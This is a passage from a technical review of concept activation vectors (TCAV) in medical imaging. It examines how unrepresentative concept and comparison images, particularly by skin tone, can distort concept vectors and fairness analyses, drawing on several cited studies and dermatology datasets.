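These figures don't carry over directly to TCAV, which doesn't imitate a model's predictions and so has no fidelity in this sense. But they show that an explanation method can work better for some groups than for others even when it doesn't use group membership. The data and the model can also cause such a gap. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to simulated data and varied the data and the model. The gap between groups grew when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same feature predicted different outcomes in different groups, and when the model lacked a relevant variable.

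The clearest example from medical imaging is a study of breast X-rays, though it again tested heat maps, not TCAV. Dense breast tissue looks white on an X-ray, as many tumours do, and can hide them. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 views of cancers. With a common type of heat map, the hottest point fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones.

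Much of this gap came from the mix of cases. Dense breasts more often had calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which the maps marked less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences, the gap shrank from 14.1 to 7.6 hits per 100 cancers and was no longer significant once Jaheen corrected for multiple tests. Jaheen also replaced each cancer with surrounding tissue and measured how far the output for "malignant" fell. It fell less in dense breasts, so the networks were relying less on the cancer there, and some of the poorer maps may have been accurate. A raw difference between two group TCAV scores could likewise come from the patients' diseases or from the model, even if nothing is wrong with the vector.

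## How can unrepresentative concept images distort a concept vector?

The simplest concept activation vector (CAV) is the mean activation of the concept images minus that of the comparison images, so the mix of patients in each set affects the vector.

Take redness as the concept, and assume that the comparison images don't show it. In the chosen layer, majority-group images without redness have mean activations $m_A$, and minority-group images without it have mean activations $m_B$. Redness shifts these means by $d_A$ in the majority and by $d_B$ in the minority. If the majority supplies a share $p$ of the concept images and a share $q$ of the comparison images, the vector is

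$$v = [p(m_A + d_A) + (1-p)(m_B + d_B)] - [q\,m_A + (1-q)\,m_B]$$

which rearranges to

$$v = p\,d_A + (1-p)\,d_B + (p-q)(m_A - m_B)$$

The first two terms average the two groups' versions of redness, weighted by how many concept images each group supplies. The last term is a multiple of the difference between the groups themselves, unrelated to redness. It disappears if both image sets have the same mix of patients.

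### When the concept looks different on different patients

Assume first that the mixes match, so only the versions of redness matter. In a hypothetical layer with two activations, redness shifts them by (1, 0) in majority patients and by (0.2, 0.98) in minority patients, so for the minority it mostly changes the second activation.

In this example, a minority patient's image has the gradient (−0.1, 1), meaning that the output for "abnormal" rises with the second activation and falls slightly with the first. The table shows how the sensitivity for this image changes with the mix of patients. Each vector is scaled to length 1 before the sensitivity is calculated.

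| Patients in both sets | CAV before scaling | Cosine similarity to the minority's direction | Sensitivity of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | (1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90% majority | (0.92, 0.098) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Half and half | (0.6, 0.49) | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Minority only | (0.2, 0.98) | 1 | 0.96 |

Redness as it appears on this patient clearly raises the output. The majority's vector gives a negative sensitivity instead, so if every minority image had this gradient, the group's TCAV score would be 0 when it should be 1. Including 10% minority images, or three in a set of 30 concept images, corrects the sign but puts the sensitivity barely above zero. With two, it would be −0.03.

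The error can also go the other way. For a minority image with the gradient (1, −0.3), the majority's vector gives a sensitivity of 1, but the sensitivity to redness as it appears on that patient is −0.09. The score would then make redness appear to count towards "abnormal" for patients in whom it counts slightly against that classification.

The number of signs that flip depends on the gradients. If they pointed in every direction equally often, the share of images with a flipped sign would be the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees. That gives 44% for the majority-only vector, 40% for the 90/10 mix and 22% for half and half. Real gradients are less evenly spread. In an extreme case described by Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*, only linear steps follow the chosen layer, so every image has the same gradient and each vector's score is exactly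 0 or 1. A distorted vector then gets the sign right for every image in a group or for none.

A concept vector learned from equal numbers of images from each group still matches neither group exactly. Its cosine similarity to each group's own direction is 0.77, so balancing the images improves the match for the minority but worsens it somewhat for the majority.

### When the two sets contain different mixes of patients

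Now assume that redness looks the same to the network in both groups, with a shift of (1, 0), but that the majority supplies 90% of the concept images and 50% of the comparison images. The last term of the formula is then 0.4 times the majority-minus-minority difference. If majority images average 3 higher on the second activation, whether or not the skin is red, the vector is

$$v = (1, 0) + 0.4 \times (0, 3) = (1, 1.2)$$

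A user would label this vector "redness", even though it is closer to the group-membership direction (cosine 0.77) than to the redness direction (0.64).

The same wrong vector can mislead more about one group than another. Suppose majority images have the gradient (0.5, 0) and minority images have (0.5, −1). Redness raises the output equally in both groups, so both group scores should be 1. The majority's sensitivity is 0.32, so its score is correct, but the minority's is −0.45, so its score is 0. The minority's score is wrong because its sensitivity to the vector includes the network's response to skin tone as well as redness.

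This kind of mismatch is easy to create by accident. A user might take concept images from a textbook that mostly shows light skin and comparison images from a more varied collection. Annotators who miss redness on dark skin would cause the same mismatch, because they would put those images in the "absent" group. Schnoor and colleagues note in *Concept activation vectors: a unifying view and adversarial attacks* that the choice of comparison images is "rather arbitrary" yet can strongly affect the vector.

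The mismatch between the concept images and the comparison images matters more than how skewed the concept images are. About 13% of the images in SkinCon, a public collection of skin photographs, show dark skin. If a user drew comparison images from it at random and the concept images showed no dark skin, the vector would gain only about 0.13 times the group difference. A balanced comparison set would increase this distortion to 0.5 times the group difference.

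The formula also casts some doubt on Tong and Kagal's view that the white majority in their concept images made their vectors for "man" and "woman" partly measure race. They used pictures of one sex as the comparison images for the other, so a white majority in both sets would cancel out of the difference of averages unless it was larger in one set.

Nicolson and colleagues produced a similar effect with synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. The second set's concept images for "red" therefore showed only triangles, while the comparison images showed all shapes. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangles" scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. In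 the second network, "red" also scored high.

They considered this score misleading, because the second network classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles correctly and so was unlikely to be using red. But the network could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes, since every red shape was a triangle. The network had also learned the association during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the concept images.

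### Why the significance test misses both errors

The significance test changes only the comparison images between runs, so it can't detect a vector that is stable but wrong. In the first example, with concept images from the majority only, the minority's score would be close to 0 run after run, and the test would show a highly significant negative effect. This is because, as Wenkmann and Garreau proved, the vector settles on a fixed limit as the number of comparison images grows if the concept images stay the same. Using ten times as many comparison images cuts the variance to about a tenth but doesn't change the limit, which includes any error due to the concept images.

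Drawing new comparison images for each run doesn't remove a mismatch between the sets if the images all come from the same pool. In the second example, suppose each run uses 50 comparison images from a pool in which half the images come from the majority. The majority's share then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A run would get the minority's sign right only if at least 37 of the 50 images came from the majority, which happens in fewer than one draw in 1,000.

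### What a trained classifier does differently

A trained linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, uses the weights that best separate the two sets, so its vector also depends on how much the activations vary within each set. An activation that varies a lot gets less weight, even if the concept shifts it.

When the activations vary independently, the classical linear discriminant divides each activation's difference in averages by that activation's variance. In the earlier redness example, the difference was (4, 3). If the second activation has four times the variance of the first, the weights become proportional to (4, 0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to (4, 3).

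Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested whether a trained classifier or a difference of average activations gives a vector closer to a concept's true direction. They made pairs of images with and without a concept by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and swapping body parts in synthetic pictures of birds. The difference in activations within a pair shows the concept's true direction for that image. The difference of averages matched this direction better on all three datasets and in all 13 layers they examined in one network, although the trained classifier was better at separating the images.

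This affected the TCAV scores. Each of the ten bird classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The trained classifiers understated the influence of these parts in two of three networks, while the difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible. In the third, all the methods did. Most of the trained classifiers sorted more than 90% of unseen images correctly, so high CAV accuracy doesn't guarantee that a vector points the right way. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that the different methods gave very similar vectors, so the size of the problem probably depends on the network and the concept.

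For patient groups, using the difference of averages could help or hurt. Pahde and colleagues proved that random variation cancels out of this difference when the variation is independent of the concept label. Group membership is not independent of the label if the majority group supplies 90% of one image set and 50% of the other, so the difference keeps the whole group term.

A trained classifier might reduce the distortion. In the second example, both sets contain both groups, so the second activation varies widely within each set. If each activation also has a variance of 1 from other causes, the linear discriminant gives (1, 0.47) instead of (1, 1.2), which is just enough to correct the minority's sign. But giving less weight to activations that vary within each set would make the vector worse if redness showed up mainly in activations that also vary with skin tone.

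### When only a handful of images come from the minority

Even a user who includes minority patients may have very few images of them. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60 example images per concept, based on how CAV accuracy changed with the size of the sets. If 10% of those 60 images come from the minority, that is six images, so few that they could easily share a body part, a camera or a disease by chance.

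In a vector fitted on all 60 images, the six count for only a tenth, so any noise they add is diluted along with their version of the concept. The noise matters more if a researcher fits a separate vector for the minority, whether to check the shared vector or to replace it. Let $L$ be the length of the true shift, $k$ the number of activations, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each activation between images, and $n$ the number of images in each set. If the activations vary independently, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

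$$\cos \approx \frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + 2k\sigma^2/n}}$$

With 1,000 activations, a shift of length 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives 0.87 for 60 images per set but only 0.48 for six. The noise in each activation is small, but it adds up across all 1,000.

Having few images from one group can also make two groups look different when they are not. Even if the network encodes redness in exactly the same direction in both groups, a vector from six minority images and one from 54 majority images would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.41. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the concept looks different on minority patients.

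Small samples seem to distort the vectors from trained classifiers more than the difference of averages. When Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of images with a timestamp, the difference of averages stayed closer to the true direction. When they mislabelled some images, the classifiers' vectors deteriorated quickly, while the difference of averages stayed largely accurate.

The significance test doesn't reveal this noise, but resampling the concept images would. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept and non-concept images as random samples, so their estimate of a vector's uncertainty can include the uncertainty due to the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau instead hold the concept images fixed. Resampling can show that six images are too few, but not that the other 54 show a different version of redness.

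### When the network barely encodes the concept

So far, we have assumed that redness shifts the activations in both groups. But a network trained mostly on light skin might have learned little about redness on dark skin, in which case $d_B$ is close to zero. Even many well-chosen images of dark skin would not yield a useful vector from that layer, because redness barely changes its activations. The user would have to try another layer or retrain the network.

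TCAV can still produce a high score for the minority in this situation. A small push along the majority's vector may well raise the output for dark-skin images, but real redness on dark skin doesn't move the activations in that direction, so the score measures the model's response to a change that never happens in those patients. The concept images don't cause this problem, but a user couldn't tell that from the score alone.

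Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and fitted vectors for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, using 70 images for each. With random comparison images, the linear classifiers used to fit the vectors sorted only 50–65% of held-out images correctly. Using images in which the concept was labelled "absent" for comparison raised this to 60–75%. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders in the photographs, accuracy was 80–90%, perhaps because these are simpler to recognise.

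The TCAV scores for many of the clinical concepts were nevertheless consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores. They did not compare patient groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network encoded the concepts worse for some patients. But if a concept is that hard to recognise in one group, a stable and medically plausible score for that group is weak evidence that the vector works there.

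### If all groups share one direction

It is quite possible that majority images are good enough. If the network encodes redness along a single direction $d$ in every group, the formula becomes

$$v = d + (p-q)(m_A - m_B)$$

If the concept and comparison images have the same mix of patients, the vector is $d$, whatever that mix is. A user could therefore fit the vector using only majority images in both sets and apply it to everyone. The minority's score might still differ, but only because the network uses redness differently for those patients, which is what TCAV is meant to detect.

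This possibility is worth taking seriously because TCAV builds on earlier research in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions inside networks. Training on varied patients may also favour a single internal measure of redness, because the later layers can then use it for every skin tone. Kim and colleagues observe that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Redness on light skin and redness on dark skin are at least as closely related, so the cosine similarity of 0.20 in the first example is probably too low.

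However, a linear classifier can succeed even when the groups don't share a direction. In the first example, redness moves both groups' images 0.77 units along the half-and-half vector. If the images vary little in other ways, one linear classifier can recognise redness accurately in both groups, even though their redness directions are almost at right angles. A CAV can therefore be highly accurate on a mixed set, or even in each group separately, and still give the wrong sign for many patients.

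A shared direction is most plausible for things that look the same on everyone, such as a ruler or a timestamp, and less plausible for redness, whose appearance depends on the skin around it. Paired images like those of Pahde and colleagues could show whether a particular network has a shared direction. If adding the concept shifts the activations in the same direction in both groups, images from the majority group are enough to define the concept vector. Testing this for redness would first require making realistic pairs of images of dark skin.

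## How much does a concept vector depend on the images that define it?

The direct test is to keep a network fixed, change the example images and compare the resulting vectors. Several teams have done this or something similar, mostly with everyday photographs and twice with images of skin lesions. They didn't compare patient groups, but their results show how easily a vector changes and what makes it change.

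### One concept, two collections of photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". The researchers fitted two vectors for each of 32 everyday concepts, including "chair", "sky" and "person", in the network's second-to-last layer. They used ADE20k, a collection of about 20,000 labelled photographs, for one vector and Pascal, a collection of about 10,000, for the other.

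Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, yet the two vectors for a concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues give a mean cosine similarity of 0.078, although the 32 values they list average 0.088. Similarity was highest for "ceiling", at 0.27, and slightly below zero for "rock", "plate" and "sofa". Two random directions in a layer with 512 activations, like this one, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so on average the two vectors were only a little more alike than chance would make them.

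Two such different vectors can both recognise chairs because a picture with a chair usually contains a floor, a table or a particular kind of room, and a classifier can use any of these clues. The most helpful clues vary between collections. Pictures of bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas those in ADE20k tend to show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the mismatch.

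They did not calculate TCAV scores from these vectors, but the scores would probably have differed a lot. Only a linear step follows the layer they used, so each score would be exactly 0 or 1. The two vectors for a typical concept are about 85 degrees apart. If the gradients for the 365 classes pointed in every direction equally often, switching image collections would change a concept's score from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, for about 47% of the classes. The explanations from a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concept labels alone, did change drastically. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

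Concept vectors from two patient groups would probably be more similar than the 0.08 measured between ADE20k and Pascal. Those datasets differ in subject, framing and labels, while photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients from the same clinic would differ in far fewer ways. The experiment also covers only one network and one layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not fit two vectors on separate halves of one collection as a baseline, so some of the mismatch could be sampling noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for "chair", where the cosine similarity was only 0.03 even though the training images included roughly 2,000 pictures of chairs from ADE20k and 800 from Pascal.

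It would also help to know whether the ADE20k vector for "chair" can pick out chairs in Pascal. If it can, both vectors probably capture the chair itself and differ in the other clues they capture. Otherwise, they may have little to do with chairs in general.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise users to choose concept images that resemble the model's training data. This advice could backfire in dermatology, because it would favour concept images of light skin for a model trained mostly on light skin.

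### Recognising a concept from its surroundings

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a classifier can recognise a concept from the accompanying clues alone, using 148 kinds of object and a network trained on everyday photographs. For "horse", they first fitted an ordinary vector with 50 images that contained a horse and 50 that didn't. They then collected 50 images that this first classifier had wrongly marked as containing a horse and used them as the concept images for a second vector, so none of the images used to fit the second vector contained a horse.

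Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier on images with and without the real object. The ordinary classifiers sorted 81% of the images correctly and the ones trained on mistakes sorted 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. They conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from things that merely tend to accompany the concept.

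The two vectors are similar partly because the researchers chose the mistaken images for lying far along the first vector, so the second was bound to resemble it. Some of the mistakes may also reflect real features of the object. For example, a classifier that mistakes a cow for a horse may be responding to the legs and brown coat rather than the field behind them. Even so, the experiment shows that a classifier can reach 74% accuracy without a single example of the concept. A "redness" classifier that did equally well on dark skin could be relying on the body part or the type of disease.

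In the same study, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", fitted on images from one collection, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. A rough comparison with the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests that vectors for two different concepts from the same source can be much more similar than vectors for one concept from two sources, although the two studies used different networks and layers.

### Entanglement, position and layers

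Nicolson and colleagues give precise definitions of some ways in which a vector can mean something other than its label. They call a vector $v_1$ for one concept entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept also lie further along it than images without:

$$a_2^+ \cdot v_1 > a_2^- \cdot v_1$$

Here $a_2^+$ stands for the activations of any image with the second concept and $a_2^-$ for those of any image without it.

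In their synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, entanglement grew as colour and shape became more closely linked. When every shape could have every colour, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, a small similarity appeared. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The vector for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", because a shape can have only one colour, so in this network "red" partly meant "not blue and not green".

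A dermatology network might learn something similar. If redness and dark skin rarely appeared together in its training images, its direction for "redness" could partly mean "not dark skin". The problem would then come from the training data, and better concept images might not help much.

Concept images can also cause entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues found that "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" in a network for everyday photographs. Many of their example pictures of hedges showed a path or road alongside.

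A vector can also depend on position, so that images with the concept in one place lie further along it than images with the concept elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues tested this using concept images with stripes only on the left or only on the right. In the type of network they used, each activation belongs to a region of the image, so they could see which regions contributed to a vector. Each vector relied on the side where its concept images had stripes. When the stripes could be anywhere, single vectors still relied more on some regions than others, but these differences cancelled out when the vectors were averaged.

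The choice of examples affected the TCAV scores as well. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" scored high, while the scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Both results were correct, because the class depended on position. But a user who had collected only right-hand examples and labelled them "stripes" would have concluded that stripes didn't matter for this class. A "redness" vector defined with light-skin images risks the same kind of error when applied to dark skin.

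The remaining definition concerns layers. Let $f$ be the calculations that turn the activations of one layer into those of a later layer. A vector $v_1$ in the first layer and a vector $v_2$ in the later one are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

In other words, a push along $v_1$ must have exactly the same effect as a push along $v_2$. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires $f$ to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step of $v_1$. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition, so vectors for "the same" concept in two layers normally mean somewhat different things.

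TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In the network for coloured shapes, the concept "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. The layers split evenly for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in this network and 2.1% in a photo classifier. But at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest in 23% of combinations in the first network and 14% in the second. A difference between two patient groups in one layer could also disappear or reverse in another. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used concept vectors in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for entanglement, position or layer effects.

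### Changing only the comparison images

In the melanoma network that Nicolson and colleagues studied, CAVs for the clinical concepts were more accurate when the comparison images were "absent" images rather than random ones. The concept images stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from changing the comparison images.

For several features, the experts' labels distinguished a regular form, which suggests a harmless mole, from an irregular one, which suggests melanoma. The vectors for such opposites should point in different directions, but using "absent" images for comparison, which improved accuracy, often made them the most similar pairs of all. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative similarity to every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images.

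Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the vectors for opposite concepts are similar because they share the same comparison images, and conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts on their labels. A slightly kinder interpretation is that both vectors may largely represent the presence of vessels, since the "absent" images show neither regular nor irregular ones. To find a direction for irregularity, a user would have to compare irregular vessels with regular ones. Either way, a high score for "irregular vascular structures" is not good evidence that the network responds to irregularity.

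The TCAV scores looked much the same with both kinds of comparison image, so a user couldn't have spotted the problem from the scores.

The test also included dark borders, rulers and other features of the photographs unrelated to the disease. For dark borders, the vector relied mainly on the top edge of the picture. When the researchers randomly flipped the example images so that borders appeared on different sides, accuracy rose and more layers gave significant scores, so more varied examples produced a better vector, at least by these measures. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a clear answer, because the scores for "ruler" pointed in opposite directions in two layers whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

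### How many images are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much concept vectors vary when the random set of comparison images changes. They tested "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a photo classifier, and other concepts in data on incomes and film reviews. They define a vector's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated runs. In theory, this variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images.

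In practice, the benefit of adding images depends on the linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to their measurements, where $N$ is the number of images and $b$ is the variance that remains however many images the user adds. For the difference of averages in one layer of the photo classifier, $a$ was 7.24 and $b$ was 0.01, so going from 10 images to 100 cuts the variance by 89%. For the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, $a$ was 3.01 and $b$ was 0.49, so the same increase cuts the variance by only 34%. One possible reason is that the theory assumes the software finds the best possible classifier every time, while real training stops at slightly different solutions. With logistic regression, the variance at first rose as the researchers added images and fell only after about 200.

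A steadier vector doesn't always give a steadier TCAV score. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is 0.1 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 with 50 comparison images. The estimate will be positive in about 69% of runs. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the estimate is almost always positive. But if the true sensitivity is 0, the estimate will be positive in about half of runs, however many comparison images are used. If a class contains many images with sensitivities close to 0, its score can keep changing from run to run.

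Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs, each with a modest number of comparison images, to get a stable score. Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the variance of the average. They recommend using more images per run to get a stable vector, which a developer might need to remove a bias from a model.

Schnoor and colleagues question the first part of this advice, because dividing a fixed number of images among more runs makes each vector noisier. They suggest using all the images for a single vector and replacing the plain count of signs with their graded votes. Under their assumptions, this can give the same average score as many runs, with no more variance. Their recommendation applies to the graded score, so a user who keeps the plain count still has reason to average over several runs.

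None of this advice specifies how many concept images a user needs from each patient group, and Wenkmann and Garreau varied only the comparison images. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which presents a variant of TCAV, discusses how to choose concept images. It notes that a user could define a colour with plain patches or with coloured objects, and recommends the set whose null scores (the baseline for what chance would produce) vary least. This makes real effects easier to detect. But a uniform set of images of light-skinned patients might well meet this criterion more easily than a varied set.

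### Stable scores across three skin-lesion datasets

Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 48 networks to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles, using 16 designs and three datasets (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). The concept images all came from a fourth collection, labelled with the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. For each network, they fitted 20 vectors for each of eight concepts, such as "irregular streaks". They then calculated TCAV scores on images from all three datasets, although each network had been trained on only one.

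The linear classifiers recognised the concepts moderately well, with a mean F1 score of 0.705, compared with about 0.51 for classifiers trained on random labels. F1 combines the share of a concept's images that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Of the TCAV results, 78.1% differed significantly from the random baseline.

Schwinghammer and colleagues combined the TCAV scores into averages. Where a concept should count against a class, they first subtracted its score from 1, so that 1 always meant the expected result. For networks trained on the same dataset, the median of these averages hardly depended on which images the researchers tested, differing by 0.022 on average and 0.054 at most. Some individual networks varied more, by up to 0.238 for one trained on HAM10000. The two largest differences were both in scores for melanoma images, of which HAM10000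 has only 465.

These results don't contradict those of Ramaswamy and colleagues, because the two teams changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Concept and comparison images | Network | Mean cosine similarity below 0.1 |
| Nicolson and colleagues, melanoma test | Type of comparison image | Network and concept images | Different accuracy and similarities, but similar scores |
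| Wenkmann and Garreau | Sample of comparison images | Network and concept images | Steadier vectors with more images, but not always steadier scores |
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | Networks and test images | Collection of concept images | Median scores differed by 0.022 on average between test datasets |

Schwinghammer and colleagues applied the same vectors to all three test datasets within each network, so any difference in the scores had to come from the gradients for the new images. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the vectors instead. A score could depend heavily on the concept images and very little on the images to which a user applies the vector.

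The choice of layer may also have kept the scores stable. Schwinghammer and colleagues took their vectors from just after the last convolutional layer, close to the output. If only linear steps follow, the score cannot depend on the test images. Nonlinear layers after that point would allow some variation, but the fewer there are, the less the scores can differ. Averaging over concepts can also hide differences. If one concept's score rises by 0.2 and another's falls by 0.2, the average stays the same.

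The datasets differed in technical ways, such as the brightness and contrast of images from different hospitals. The researchers chose not to study biological differences between patients, so we can learn little about skin tone from the results.

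## Whose images define medical concepts, and are they labelled alike across skin tones?

How well a concept vector suits a group of patients depends partly on whether the concept images include that group. For most medical uses, nobody can check this, because researchers usually take the images from existing collections that contain little information about the patients. The concept labels in those collections may also depend on skin tone.

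### Where the concept images come from

Few public collections of medical images have expert labels for concepts, so researchers tend to reuse the same ones. One of them is Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 skin lesions labelled with the seven-point checklist for melanoma. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) used 823 of its images and 200 from a smaller collection, PH², in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, which applies TCAV to a network that distinguishes melanoma, ordinary moles and a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. Each concept appeared in between 25 and 690 images, depending on the concept and the collection. They describe the diagnoses and concepts in both collections but not the patients' skin tone, age or sex.

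The two collections would have been little help in studying skin tone. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* that neither has labels for skin type, race or ethnicity. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report in *SkinCon* that both lack images of dark skin.

Lucieri and colleagues took their concept and comparison images from the same collections, so the two sets probably had much the same mix of patients. In the formula for the difference of averages, the term for the difference between groups would then be close to zero, leaving almost purely the light-skin version of each concept. This may not matter much for a streak inside a dark mole, but it could matter more for "regression structures", which dermatologists recognise partly as areas whiter than the surrounding skin.

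In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) again used Derm7pt for skin lesions. They also studied networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, the disease Kim and colleagues used in their medical test of TCAV. For these, they took concepts from STARE, a collection of 400 retinal photographs with more than 40 kinds of expert annotation, and merged the annotations into nine concepts so that each had at least 45 examples. The networks were trained on a different collection, EyePACS, and they don't describe the patients, so readers can't tell whether the people whose eyes defined "haemorrhage" resembled those in the training data.

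There can also be many more images than patients. For the breast tissue model, *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes at least 100 patches for each of six concepts, cut from 45 slides. The patches come from at most 45 patients, and possibly far fewer for any one concept. All 45 slides came from one teaching hospital, although the researchers tested the model on slides from 37 sites. They say that race, ethnicity and age were not consistently available, which limited any analysis by patient group.

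Letting software choose the concepts doesn't avoid the problem. In *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*, Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021) used software to cut heart scans into segments and group these by the network's activations into 65 clusters of 5 to 511 segments. Some of the clusters then served as concepts. The researchers count independence from the user as an advantage, but the clusters still depend on which patients were scanned. The scans came from a public competition, with 70 patients for training and 30 for development. The researchers report the diagnoses and scanner models, but not the patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

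The clearest exception is a study from outside imaging, *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, in which Brenner, Knispel and colleagues applied TCAV to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Some of their concept examples came from 45 patients at their own hospital, reported as 25 men with an average age of 45 and 20 women with an average age of 42. They don't report ethnicity, but readers can see that both sexes are well represented.

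In chest imaging, concept labels may come from radiologists' written reports rather than from the images. In a test of *FastCAV*, the researchers used a program that searches these reports for mentions of a finding. The concept then depends on what radiologists chose to mention, so any difference in how they write about different patients would affect which images are used to define it. CAV accuracy was lower when the comparison images had reports that ruled the finding out than when they were chosen at random, the opposite of what Nicolson and colleagues found for melanoma. One possible explanation is that radiologists mostly rule out a finding when something in the image suggests it, which would make those images harder to distinguish from images that show the finding.

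### SkinCon

SkinCon is the main attempt to cover a wider range of concepts and skin tones in dermatology. Daneshjou and colleagues labelled 3,230 photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Two dermatologists chose the 48 concepts, which describe the shape, texture and colour of many skin diseases, not only melanoma. In the Fitzpatrick17k part, 22 of the concepts have at least 50 images each.

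Groh and colleagues assembled Fitzpatrick17k from two online atlases of skin disease. Of its 16,577 images, 7,755 show the lightest skin types (I and II) and 2,168 show the darkest (V and VI), a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The dataset has no images of type VI skin for 25 of its 114 diseases.

Annotators who were not dermatologists judged the skin types from the photographs. Groh and colleagues compared these judgments with a dermatologist's on 312 images. The annotators exactly matched the dermatologist on only 25% of type III images and 59% of type VI images, and came within one type on 71% to 85%, depending on the skin type. This disagreement is a good reason to compare broad groups such as "light" and "dark" instead of single types.

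DDI contains far fewer images but has a better balance of skin tones. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) describes how researchers searched a decade of Stanford clinic records for Black patients who had a skin biopsy. Where possible, they matched each lesion with one from a light-skinned patient of the same gender, similar age and same diagnosis. They confirmed skin type from clinical notes and photographs. This produced 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin, and the version in SkinCon adds 241 of types III and IV. However, DDI contains only lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, so it probably has few of the rashes in which redness matters most. Only 235 of its images are labelled "erythema", compared with 2,139 in the Fitzpatrick17k part (a count that includes some images later excluded as unsuitable). A user who needs many examples of redness will therefore rely mostly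 on Fitzpatrick17k, which is less balanced.

A single dermatologist labelled the concepts, and Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. In one check, a second dermatologist reviewed 323 images with their existing labels and agreed with 97.6% of 1,082 labels. This check can reveal wrong labels but not missing ones, because the dermatologist was only asked to confirm the concepts already marked.

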